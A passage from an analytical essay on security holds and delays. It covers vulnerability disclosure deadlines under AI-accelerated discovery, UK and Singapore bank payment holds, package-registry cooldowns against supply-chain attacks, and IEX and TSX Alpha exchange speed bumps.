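In a 2008 model by Arora and colleagues, a planner acting for society decides how long a flaw stays secret, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. Patching quickly costs the vendor money, while its customers bear most of the losses from attacks. Without a deadline, the vendor therefore patches later than would be best for society. A deadline makes delay more expensive for the vendor, but publishing the flaw at once would expose users before anyone could write a patch.

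A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows both mistakes. Suppose finishing a patch in T weeks costs the vendor 100/T units. Users lose 1 unit a week while the flaw is secret and unpatched, and 16 units a week once it is public and unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses. Without a deadline, the vendor minimises 100/T + T/4 by taking 20 weeks. If the researcher publishes at once, the vendor minimises 100/T + 4T by taking 5 weeks.

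| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of writing it | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Week 5 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 weeks | Week 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 weeks | Week 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| None | Week 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

A ten-week deadline is best. The vendor finishes the patch exactly on time, because taking another week would save it at most 1 unit of work and add 4 units to its losses. Immediate publication produces a patch just as fast as a five-week deadline does, but at four times the total cost.

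The best deadline in this example is √(K/h), where K is the 100 in the cost of patching and h is the weekly loss while the flaw is secret. If AI quadruples h, because more attackers find secret flaws on their own, the best deadline falls from 10 weeks to 5. If AI also cuts K to a quarter by making patches easier to write, the best deadline falls to two and a half weeks. It stays above zero as long as patches take any work. The example leaves out testing and slow installation, which are both reasons for a longer deadline.

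All of this assumes that vendors respond to publicity. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested that assumption by comparing how long vendors took to patch public and secret flaws, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw 137% more likely to do so on any given day. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies, and vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts or because its analysis helped them.

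However, the flaws were not chosen for disclosure at random. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted the study's records from 2001 to 2003 and found that a simple comparison did not support the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. That may be because researchers kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors hurried to fix those anyway. The study's statistical model is more informative than the plot because it adjusts for severity, but it can adjust only for recorded differences. The direction of its result matches Project Zero's experience. The 29-day figure describes vendors of twenty years ago, and even then the faster patch meant that the flaw was public for some weeks before it was fixed.

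### What AI has done to the assumptions

Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argues that the 90-day rule depends on four assumptions. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* lists them: whoever found the flaw is probably the only one who knows about it, anyone else who finds it will take their time, the vendor has a comfortable head start on the patch, and attackers will need days or weeks to turn the patch into an exploit.

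In April 2026 Anand reported a flaw in an online shop that let anyone check out without paying. Ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. At that pace, about two dozen people would find the flaw independently before a 90-day deadline. If one finder in twenty were a criminal, the chance that all of them were honest would be about 30%, compared with 67% for a 30-day deadline. A checkout error is probably easier to find than a flaw in an operating system, so the pace may not be typical.

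Other evidence also suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common, but it doesn't include a rate. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, but doesn't give the total number of reports. Anthropic says that it sees more rediscovery as models improve. In Commey's race, each rediscovery could substitute for the information that the researcher is keeping secret.

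Anand also tested the fourth assumption by giving a language model the changes from several security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites. He had a working exploit in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced specialists days.

An embargo, an agreement to keep a vulnerability secret until a set date while vendors prepare fixes, can end early if someone else publishes a similar flaw. This happened in 2026 with Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. In late April a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan. Copy Fail gave attackers full control of nearly every version of Linux since 2017, and The Decoder reports that Iranian attackers were using it within days. A week later the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had a related flaw, Dirty Frag, under a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute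 Linux. The embargo lasted only a few hours because other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

Attackers may need even less than a patch to find a flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, who describes using AI agents to find a secret flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison commented that open-source embargoes appear incompatible with discovery at this speed. This is one person's experience with one flaw, and Madhavapeddy knows the software far better than most attackers would, but it weakens the case for early notices. Project Zero has long argued that naming an affected product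 gives attackers nothing useful, because all complex software has flaws. That was a good argument when searching a product for an unknown flaw took months. An early notice still contains less than Madhavapeddy knew, so it is unclear how much it now helps an attacker.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The largest test of an embargo so far involved PHP, the programming language used by around 70% of websites. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an AI model to find two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server. The PHP Foundation, which funds the language's development, prepared a fix with a few partners for release on 21 October.

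ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* says that details of the PHP flaws leaked two days early and that one company released its patch ahead of time. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* puts the early release only a few hours before the planned time and names the company as Chainguard, which allegedly published software packages containing the fixes. Somebody may have known about the flaws well before either event. On 17 October, one of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract attackers recorded an attempt to use them. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them.

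The first reported attempts to exploit the flaws came within 19 minutes of the fix's release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*. Users had almost no time to install it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, as did the Australian cyber agency's website, which carried its advice on the flaws.

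Installing the patch was also harder than it sounded. Customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for those companies to install it. Administrators had to restart the web server or the old code would keep running, as Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) explains. Version numbers were unreliable, and external scans both missed vulnerable servers and flagged safe ones, so many teams could not tell whether they were safe. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer received updates. A longer embargo would have done little to protect most of those installations.

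Three weeks later, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The security company Hacktron reports in *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* that the worst known campaign gained control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including two that belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Hacktron attributes the small number of break-ins mainly to the difficulty of the attack, which has to be adapted to each target. In its own tests, the best commercial AI models adapted the attack in hours, while the open-weight models it tried failed to do so. If open-weight models catch up, the next flaw of this kind could do far more damage.

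Defenders' shutdowns and rapid patching may also have helped, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the attack's difficulty. In early December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The count of confirmed break-ins may be too low. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that attackers could read passwords from a server's memory without leaving a program behind, and that thieves often wait weeks before using or selling them.

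The PHP team also had a chance to fix the problem before the two months of secrecy. The PHP Foundation's own review found that its team had known of the underlying issue for two years, had not seen it as urgent, and had debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. No outside deadline forced a decision, but a deadline would not have given the Foundation more staff, and it has only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

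### How quickly attackers now move

The Zero Day Clock, a public dashboard, estimates that the average time from a flaw's publication to its first confirmed use in an attack fell from a week in 2025 to a day in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, cited the figures at a conference in November. The dashboard's forecast for 2027 is one minute, but this appears to simply extend the trend and would be hard to defend in detail.

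The average covers only flaws that attackers eventually use, and they never use most flaws. Microsoft fixed a record 1,407 vulnerabilities in its regular October update, and Help Net Security counted one with confirmed attacks at the time of release. Administrators therefore need to install a patch within a day for only a small share of flaws, but they often cannot tell in advance which ones. So Silvanovich advises planning as if attackers had an exploit the moment a patch appears, while calling this an imperfect model of what they do.

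### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it used to find a few a year. Silvanovich argues that each vulnerability is now more dangerous to leave open because someone else is more likely to find it. She also argues that keeping details secret after a patch gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic adds that AI can help write the fixes. The greater chance of rediscovery and the help with fixes both shorten the best deadline in the worked example.

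Vendors raised three objections when Project Zero consulted them. They said a sudden cut to the deadline would make flaws public before they could fix them. It would also push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones. Finally, some vendors might stop trying if they had no hope of meeting the deadline. Project Zero responded by spreading the change over more than a year. The third objection is serious, because a deadline speeds up work only if the vendor can still meet it.

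The growing number of reports makes disclosure deadlines harder to enforce. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found with its Claude models, including an early version of Mythos Preview, and knew of patches for only 629. It had not published some serious ones that had passed the 90-day deadline, and it has now given their maintainers another 30 days. A researcher who sends more reports than anyone can fix must either publish many unpatched flaws or let deadlines pass without publishing, which vendors will soon notice.

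Anthropic tries to reduce the load on maintainers by agreeing on a pace with them before it sends many reports to one project, and by including a suggested patch where it can. It also makes exceptions for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. These measures shorten the response time as well as the delay, so they matter at least as much as the new number of days.

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws, while Project Zero uses one deadline for all flaws, arguing that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find them. That is true, but the expected harm is the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage, so a more damaging flaw deserves a shorter deadline even if it is no easier to find. Project Zero's better argument is that a single deadline needs no negotiation and a computer can apply it to hundreds of reports.

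### Faster patching and other emergency protection

Silvanovich finds that when a vendor has to fix a flaw in an emergency, testing and delivering the patch usually cause more delay than writing it. A faulty update can destroy data or leave a phone unable to start, so vendors release updates to a few users first and watch for problems. Many devices check for updates only at set intervals, and people put off restarting them. AI that writes patches faster does not shorten these delays.

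Some vendors prepare a switch that lets them turn off part of a program remotely. In 2019 Apple used one to disable group calls in FaceTime after users discovered that callers could listen in before anyone answered. The vendor can test the program with the feature off long before an emergency, and the instruction to turn it off is small enough to reach everyone quickly. Meta has shipped two versions of the same component in its video-calling software so that it can switch between them. Such switches protect users while the vendor finishes a patch, but they cover only the parts of a program that the vendor made switchable in advance.

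Organisations that use the software can also limit the damage from a flaw they don't yet know about, for instance by keeping administrators' login pages off the public internet. O'Brien wants them to measure how fast they contain an attack instead of how fast they patch. In September 2026 AI agents attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a group of volunteers who warn organisations about flaws. The institute detected the attack after 19 minutes, but didn't start responding until 19 hours later and needed another nine hours to contain it. In Schwartau's formula, the detection time (D) was short but the reaction time (R) was more than a day, and a faster patch would not have shortened either.

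### Smaller embargo groups

Vendors could try to limit leaks by sharing details of unpublished flaws with fewer people. Project Zero already refuses most requests to share its reports with affected third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include.

A smaller group might have prevented the early release of the PHP fixes. It would not have kept the Dirty Frag embargo from failing, because outsiders found the same class of flaw independently. It is also unclear whether it would have stopped the attacker Amazon saw on 17 October, who may have had a leak or may have found the flaws independently. Smaller groups also leave more defenders waiting. A hosting company outside the group starts work when the attackers do, and its customers have to wait for it. As independent discovery becomes more common, secrecy protects less and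 this drawback stays the same, so a short embargo among the people who must write and deliver the patch seems easier to justify than a long one among many.

Anand advises administrators to install patches immediately instead of waiting for a monthly maintenance day. That is sound for a known flaw under attack, but dangerous as a rule for all new software. On the day PHP released its fix, someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this version collected passwords and access keys from the machines that ran it. Some organisations wait before installing new packages because of attacks like this.

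## Holds on bank payments and on new software packages

Nearly all the payments that banks process and the new packages that software teams install are legitimate, but a single bad one can do its damage within minutes. A hold gives screeners time to find it. A bank's fraud team and its software screen payments, while a loose collection of security companies, volunteers and registry staff screens new packages.

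### Suspicious transfers in the UK

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for instance by posing as a seller or a romantic partner. Because the customer has given a valid instruction, British banks used to have to carry it out, even if they warned the customer first, as Evans and Patel (2024) explain in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*. The money had to reach the recipient's account by the end of the next business day. According to EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time*, the industry body UK Finance had long asked for permission to delay high-risk payments.

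Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold suspicious payments for longer. The limit is now four business days after the bank receives the order, according to a Treasury policy note reproduced by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*, a law firm's summary last updated in March 2026, describes the extension as 72 hours. The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must have those grounds by the end of the next business day, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). If a customer orders a payment on Monday and the bank has grounds for suspicion by the end of Tuesday, it can hold the money until Friday. Weekends don't count, so a payment ordered on a Thursday could be held until the following Wednesday.

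The bank is supposed to use the delay to contact the customer or a relevant third party and then decide whether to pay. The delay may last no longer than this takes, and Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) notes that the bank must tell the customer about it.

The British hold on bank payments starts only once the bank suspects fraud, so it is not routine. The bank must become suspicious before the money leaves, and many British transfers arrive within seconds. The extra days therefore give it more time to respond but little more time to detect the fraud. They still help against romance scams, where the victim may need several conversations before believing the bank.

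The power is also optional. Banks gained a strong reason to use it in October 2024, when they became responsible for reimbursing most victims of this kind of fraud. But the timing makes the hold hard to evaluate, because either change could explain a fall in losses after that month. No published evaluation appears to isolate the effect of the hold. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment* reviews the government's impact assessment, but that assessment was a forecast. An evaluation would need data on how many payments banks held, how many of those were fraudulent, and how many customers insisted on paying anyway.

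### New security tokens in Singapore

Singapore requires banks to impose a 12-hour hold whenever someone activates a digital security token, the part of a banking app that approves logins and payments. A thief who has tricked a customer into giving up login details may be able to activate a token on another phone and approve transfers from there. During the hold, the bank must block the steps a thief would take to empty the account unnoticed. In the regulator's original proposal, as described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dealing with Digitally Enabled Scams* (2023), these include adding new payees and raising transaction limits. The rule took effect in December 2024 as part of the Shared Responsibility Framework.

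Activating a token triggers the hold no matter who does it, so a customer who has just bought a new phone waits as long as a thief does. The real customer is often best placed to raise the alarm, because they know whether the activation was genuine. If a thief activates a token at 11 p.m., a customer who sees the bank's message immediately has the full 12 hours to call the bank, while one who sees it at 7 a.m. has four.

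The British and Singaporean holds cover different frauds. Singapore's 12-hour wait after activation doesn't protect a victim who sends money to a scammer from a phone set up years ago, which is the case the British rule addresses. Singapore's hold doesn't seem to have been evaluated separately either. Banks took on several other duties under the same framework, so a change in total scam losses would not show how much the wait contributed.

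### How a malicious package spreads

Programmers build most software from packages, pieces of reusable code downloaded from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A project often accepts a range of versions of a package instead of a single one. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* points out that this means trusting code nobody has written yet. The next time a computer assembles the program, it may install a version released minutes earlier. Many projects also use a bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, that looks for new versions and proposes them to the programmers.

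An attacker who takes over one maintainer's account can reach thousands of projects. In September 2025 an attacker did this with chalk, debug and about a dozen other npm packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The attacker's versions replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses so that payments went to the attacker. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* says the malicious versions were available for about two hours.

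On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a package that programs use to send web requests. npm removed them within three hours, but the attack still affected Google customers in 13 countries. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) describes several similar attacks.

A cooldown is a setting that blocks a package version until it reaches a chosen age. The update bot Renovate introduced one in 2019 to protect projects from withdrawn packages, not from attacks. npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of release, which could break projects that had adopted it immediately. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history.

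### One attack with and without a wait

In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* gives the times of publication, warning and removal. The last two columns of the table show two imaginary projects that check for updates at 23:00, one of which has a three-day cooldown.

| Time (UTC) | At npm | No cooldown | Three-day cooldown |
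|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August, 22:32 | Attackers publish the malicious versions | Uses the old version | Uses the old version |
| 26 August, 23:00 | Malicious versions still available | Installs one, which steals passwords and keys | Refuses it as 28 minutes old |
| 27 August, 02:44 | npm receives a warning | Keys already stolen | Uses the old version |
| 27 August, by 03:44 | npm removes the malicious versions | Still has to find the malware and replace its keys | Nothing to clean up |
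| 29 August, 22:32 | Malicious versions long gone | | Cooldown would have ended |

In Schwartau's formula, detection (D) took 4 hours 12 minutes and reaction (R) took at most an hour. The three-day wait (P) would have left almost 67 hours to spare, and a one-day wait would also have been enough. Thousands of developers who had no wait in place lost passwords and keys overnight.

The reaction was this fast because the registry could withdraw the malicious versions for everyone at once. A single discovery therefore protects every project still waiting to install the new version, whereas a bank has to investigate each suspicious payment and a software patch protects only the users who install it.

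### How many attacks a wait would stop

In November 2025 the security engineer William Woodruff reviewed ten prominent attacks from the previous two years and recommended a seven-day cooldown. Eight of the ten attacks were detected less than a week after they began, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). Woodruff estimated that the cooldown would reduce exposure by 80 to 90%, according to *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026).

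Ten attacks is a small sample, and all ten were well known. Unnoticed attacks can't appear in such a review, so the true share that a one-week delay would stop is probably lower. One of the ten was the backdoor in XZ, a widely used compression tool. The attacker had spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust, and the malicious code circulated for about five weeks in 2024 before an engineer looking into slow logins found it.

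Larger reviews broadly support Woodruff. GitHub reviewed 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concluded that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the malicious releases that registries removed quickly. The data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published from December 2025 through October 2026. Only 7% of them, or roughly 380, were legitimate packages that attackers had taken over, but these accounted for more than 99% of the downloads, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026). A cooldown is well suited to takeovers of popular packages because people tend to catch them within hours.

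Some attacks last much longer than any practical waiting period. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. A cooldown of a day, or even a year, would not have stopped a project from installing one of the older packages. The campaign was small, though, with 40,000 downloads. Axios, at 100 million downloads a week, gets that many in about four minutes.

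The best length for the wait is not settled. Tassio (2026), a doctoral student at the University of Kansas, combined detection times from GitHub's database of security warnings with npm download figures and recommended eight days. GitHub chose three, arguing that registries remove most malicious versions of popular packages within hours and that a longer wait would hold updates back unnecessarily. A one-day wait would have stopped the attacks on Nx and axios, so either length would work against attacks like these. The extra five days help only when a malicious version takes more than three days to detect, and they delay every harmless update.

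### Settings and defaults

The makers of package managers, the programs that download and install packages, have added cooldowns quickly. Willison (2026) lists cooldown settings added to Bun in October 2025, Deno and uv in December, pip in January 2026 and npm in February. Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Package Manager Trends* that Yarn, Bundler and several others had followed by early September. Gooding (2026) reported in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* that Rust's package manager would get an optional cooldown too.

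Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that only 135 of them, or 9%, had adopted its cooldown at any point in the ten months to April 2026. A seven-day delay was by far the most common choice. Of the 92 adoptions with a known motive, 83 involved security, and in 43 of those a programmer was responding to a warning from an automated checking tool. None of the projects that adopted the cooldown dropped it entirely.

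In July 2026 GitHub made Dependabot wait three days by default before proposing an update to a new package version (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). This probably did more for the adoption of cooldowns than the optional settings had, because Dependabot handles more than 65% of automated package updates on GitHub. The wait applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so a programmer who installs the newest version by hand still gets it at once unless the package manager has its own cooldown.

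A cooldown can also fail without anyone noticing. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one project from their study because somebody had typed "default" where Dependabot expected "default-days", so its four-day cooldown had no effect. Investigators of a later attack on Nx found that an old version of the package manager pnpm ignored the cooldown setting. Both npm and pnpm now stop with an error on an unrecognised setting.

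Package holds seem to cause little disruption in ordinary use. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a company that routes its downloads through a gate with a seven-day wait for npm and PyPI. In the first twelve days the gate refused 71 downloads, and the ones Jurković checked were all normal releases. Nearly everything a cooldown stops is harmless, as expected when the hold applies to every package. This is tolerable because the old version usually still works, whereas a customer waiting for a bank to release a house deposit has no substitute for the money.

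### If everyone waits, who finds the malware?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, the programmer Cal Paterson objects that a cooldown works only because other people don't have one. Paterson calls those who install new versions at once "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". When they get hacked, everyone notices, and the registry removes the package before the cautious users' wait is over. On this view, if everyone waited a week, the malware would go unnoticed for a week longer.

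Woodruff replies that the early warning comes mainly from security companies, which have a financial interest in finding malware before their competitors do. They can download a new version and inspect its code as soon as it appears, without running it on a customer's computer. Registry staff and package maintainers also have reasons to look. Woodruff also thinks that everyone is unlikely to wait, because some people will always want the newest version.

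The reply is convincing for malware that a scanner can recognise. It is less convincing for an attack like the one on XZ, which was discovered because someone running the software noticed odd behaviour. With fewer early users, such discoveries would be less likely. Neither Woodruff nor GitHub has published a count of how many attacks were found first by scanners and how many through victims, so the claim that scanners catch "most" attacks is a reasonable inference from the speed of detection and the companies' incentives. Attackers will also adapt. GitHub acknowledges that a cooldown does little against a backdoor that lies dormant, and as more projects wait three days, attackers will have more reason to write malware that stays inactive for longer than that.

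Paterson would prefer an upload queue to individual cooldowns. The registry would hold each new version for some days before offering it to the public, and scanners and volunteers could examine it in the meantime. The registry would also notify the package's maintainers, so a maintainer whose account had been stolen would learn of a release they never made. Individual cooldowns provide no such warning. A queue would also protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, and it would make stolen accounts less valuable.

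Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but doubts that registries can easily take instant publication away from programmers who are used to it. One reader of Brockmeier's article noted that a programmer who maintains a chain of packages, each of which depends on the one before, might have to wait for each in turn. With four packages and a three-day queue, a small change could take 12 days to get through. A registry could avoid much of this delay by letting people request a queued version explicitly, while still protecting everyone who updates automatically. As of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plans for a queue.

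### Urgent security fixes

A cooldown that treats all new versions alike also delays repairs, and attackers can now turn a published patch into an exploit within hours. Dependabot therefore waits three days before proposing routine version updates, but proposes security updates without delay when someone publishes an advisory (a public notice of a flaw). Renovate and Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, have added similar exemptions. In other tools, users can make their own exceptions. A few of the projects that Tanaka and colleagues studied did so, including one that exempted cryptographic packages that need fast repairs.

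The exemption works only once an advisory exists. Maintainers often release a fix before publishing the advisory, and until the advisory is out, the bot cannot distinguish the fix from any other new version. The fix is then delayed until the cooldown ends or the advisory appears, whichever comes first. If the advisory comes ten days after the fix, a three-day cooldown delays the fix by three days and a seven-day cooldown delays it by seven. If the advisory comes after two days, either cooldown delays the fix by two days.

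A cooldown on new package releases also delays security fixes, but this matters less for most projects because they already update much more slowly. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined Maven, a package system for Java. When a fix came out before the public notice, projects usually missed the chance to install it early because they updated on their routine schedule. Most of the delay occurred before anyone had proposed the update. Projects that used Dependabot's version updates adopted new releases fastest, but few used them. The cooldown therefore has the most effect on the small group of projects that would otherwise have had the fix within a day.

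Brockmeier's readers disagreed about how much it matters if a fix is installed a few days late. One argued that most users can't tell which fixes are urgent, so they must install them all promptly. Another replied that attackers often need days to work through all the vulnerable sites, so an ordinary site can usually wait safely. Both can be right, since a bank's public website and a hobbyist's test server face very different attackers.

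Letting maintainers mark their own releases as urgent would close the gap, but an attacker who stole a maintainer's account could mark malware as urgent too. Requiring a separate advisory makes this harder but not impossible, because almost anyone can request an official number for a supposed flaw. However, requesting one draws attention to a release that the attacker wants people to install without checking it.

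## Stock exchanges that delay orders by microseconds

IEX, a US stock exchange, delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds, about a third of a millisecond. Like a package cooldown, this is a routine hold. It is meant to protect the defenders, people with standing offers to buy or sell shares, from faster traders who exploit prices that have just gone out of date.

### Trading against an outdated price

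The same share trades on many exchanges at once. News of a price change takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to federal appeals court judge Rosenbaum (2026) in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*. This delay matters most to market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell a share and profit from the gap between the two prices. When the price moves on one exchange, they have to update their offers (known as quotes) on the others. A trader with faster equipment can reach those exchanges first and buy at a price the market maker would no longer accept.

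This practice is called latency arbitrage. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority estimated that it costs investors around $5 billion a year in one part of the world's securities markets. Market makers protect themselves by offering worse prices or smaller quantities, so ordinary investors bear some of the cost. One firm told regulators it spends at least $10 million a year to reduce these losses and still can't eliminate them.

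The harm that an exchange's delay is meant to prevent is a trading loss. A market maker who loses a cent a share can recover it by charging everyone slightly more, but a hospital can't recover from a break-in that way. Exchanges are therefore useful for studying the timing of a delay, but a poor guide to how much a delay is worth when the harm is severe or permanent.

### What IEX delays and what it doesn't

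The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX as an exchange in June 2016. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC* (2016) describes how an order enters IEX's network in Secaucus, New Jersey, passes through about 38 miles of optical fibre coiled in a box, and continues to the trading computers in Weehawken. Changes and cancellations take the same route, and IEX's confirmations go back through the coil.

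Price data from other exchanges reaches IEX without passing through the coil. IEX uses the data to update pegged orders, which follow the market price automatically. For example, an investor can ask to buy at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices across all exchanges. IEX keeps these orders hidden from other traders and reprices them inside its own computers, so the updates don't go through the coil either.

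Suppose the best prices are $10.00 to buy and $10.02 to sell, and a pension fund has a pegged order on IEX to buy at the midpoint, $10.01. Those prices then fall to $9.98 and $10.00, which moves the midpoint to $9.99. A fast trader tries to sell to the fund at the old price. The times below are invented, except for IEX's 350-microsecond delay.

| Time after the fall | Without the coil | With the coil |
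|---|---|---|
| 200 microseconds | The trader sells to the fund at $10.01 | The trader's order enters the coil |
| 300 microseconds | IEX learns of the fall too late | IEX reprices the fund's order to $9.99 |
| 550 microseconds | | The trader's order arrives and finds no buyer at $10.01 |

Without the coil, the trader can buy the shares back elsewhere at $10.00 and keep a cent per share, and the fund has paid 2 cents more than the new midpoint. With the coil, IEX can be up to 350 microseconds slower than the fastest trader and still protect the fund.

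The coil doesn't protect an ordinary order at a fixed price, because it also delays the message the order's owner has to send to change it. If the trader's message reaches Secaucus after 200 microseconds and the owner's after 300, they leave the coil after 550 and 650, so the trader is still 100 microseconds ahead.

In general, suppose the trader needs *a* microseconds to reach the exchange and the owner needs *b*. If the exchange delays them by *x* and *y*, the owner wins when *b* + *y* < *a* + *x*, or

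*x* − *y* > *b* − *a*

A delay affects who wins only if it slows incoming orders and updates to resting orders by different amounts. A uniform delay never changes the winner, much as giving both sides the same AI model did little for the defender in Landolt and colleagues' game. IEX's delay works for pegged orders because the exchange updates their prices without delay.

### Why the SEC approved IEX

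Critics told the SEC that IEX's design would favour hidden orders over published ones. Traders use published orders to work out what a share is worth, so hiding more orders would leave everyone with less information. IEX replied that a published order would still trade ahead of a hidden one at the same price.

The SEC accepted that the design treats orders differently but found this was not unfair. A pegged order is supposed to follow the market, so it fails if it trades at an old price, whereas someone who posts a fixed price has asked to trade at that price. Any IEX user can place a pegged order, and nobody can pay to skip the coil. The SEC also compared the coil to putting the exchange's computers 38 miles from the nearest trader.

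The length of the delay also mattered. US rules generally stop exchanges from trading at a worse price than the best one available elsewhere, if other traders can reach that better price immediately. The law firm Parker Poe (2016) explains that SEC staff treat a delay of less than a millisecond as too small to stop a price from counting as immediately available.

To win approval, IEX had to give up its plan to let its own routing service bypass the coil when sending orders to other exchanges. The exemption would have given the service a head start over rival brokers and helped IEX win business. After those brokers objected, IEX put a second 350-microsecond delay between the service and the exchange's trading computers. It kept the faster path for updating investors' orders.

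### TSX Alpha's asymmetric delay

An asymmetric delay slows traders who accept a quote but not those who post one. Market makers can therefore update their own prices through a faster path instead of relying on the exchange to do it. TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced such a delay in 2015. Orders that would trade immediately had to wait a random 1 to 3 milliseconds, while certain orders that only posted a quote had no delay.

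But market makers can also use the extra time to avoid trading with ordinary investors. Suppose a fund wants 3,000 shares, and three exchanges, one of which delays orders, each offer 1,000 at $10.00. The fund sends an order to all three at once. Two trade immediately, and the market maker on the slow exchange sees those trades, guesses that a third order is on its way, and withdraws its quote, which traders call quote fading. The fund may then have to pay $10.01 a share for the last 1,000 shares, or $10 more in total.

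Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that Alpha's delay raised the profits of fast market makers on that exchange at the expense of other market makers and the market as a whole. The harm was greatest in shares whose prices were already most likely to move against a market maker right after a trade. An earlier version of the study reported that people accepting quotes faced higher costs across the whole Canadian market. Citadel Securities, a large high-frequency trading firm, later told the SEC that the study had found a 46% average increase in quote fading across several exchanges.

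The Bank of Canada's *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018) examined the same change but found no evidence that it affected trading costs across the market. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) compares the two studies and calls the evidence mixed.

The effect is hard to measure partly because Alpha also changed its fees in 2015. It began charging traders who post quotes and paying those who accept them, the reverse of the usual arrangement, so a change in trading costs could come from the fees, the delay or both. Alpha was also small, with about 5.4% of trades according to Markets Media, so a study could easily find no market-wide harm even if Alpha's users were worse off. One critic pointed out to the SEC that the Canadian study itself found higher costs for some investors, including fund managers.

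Chen and Foley wrote to the SEC in support of IEX's delay, so they didn't object to exchange delays in general. IEX lets an automatic price update take the faster path and doesn't let market makers choose which trades to avoid.

### Why the SEC rejected Cboe EDGA's delay

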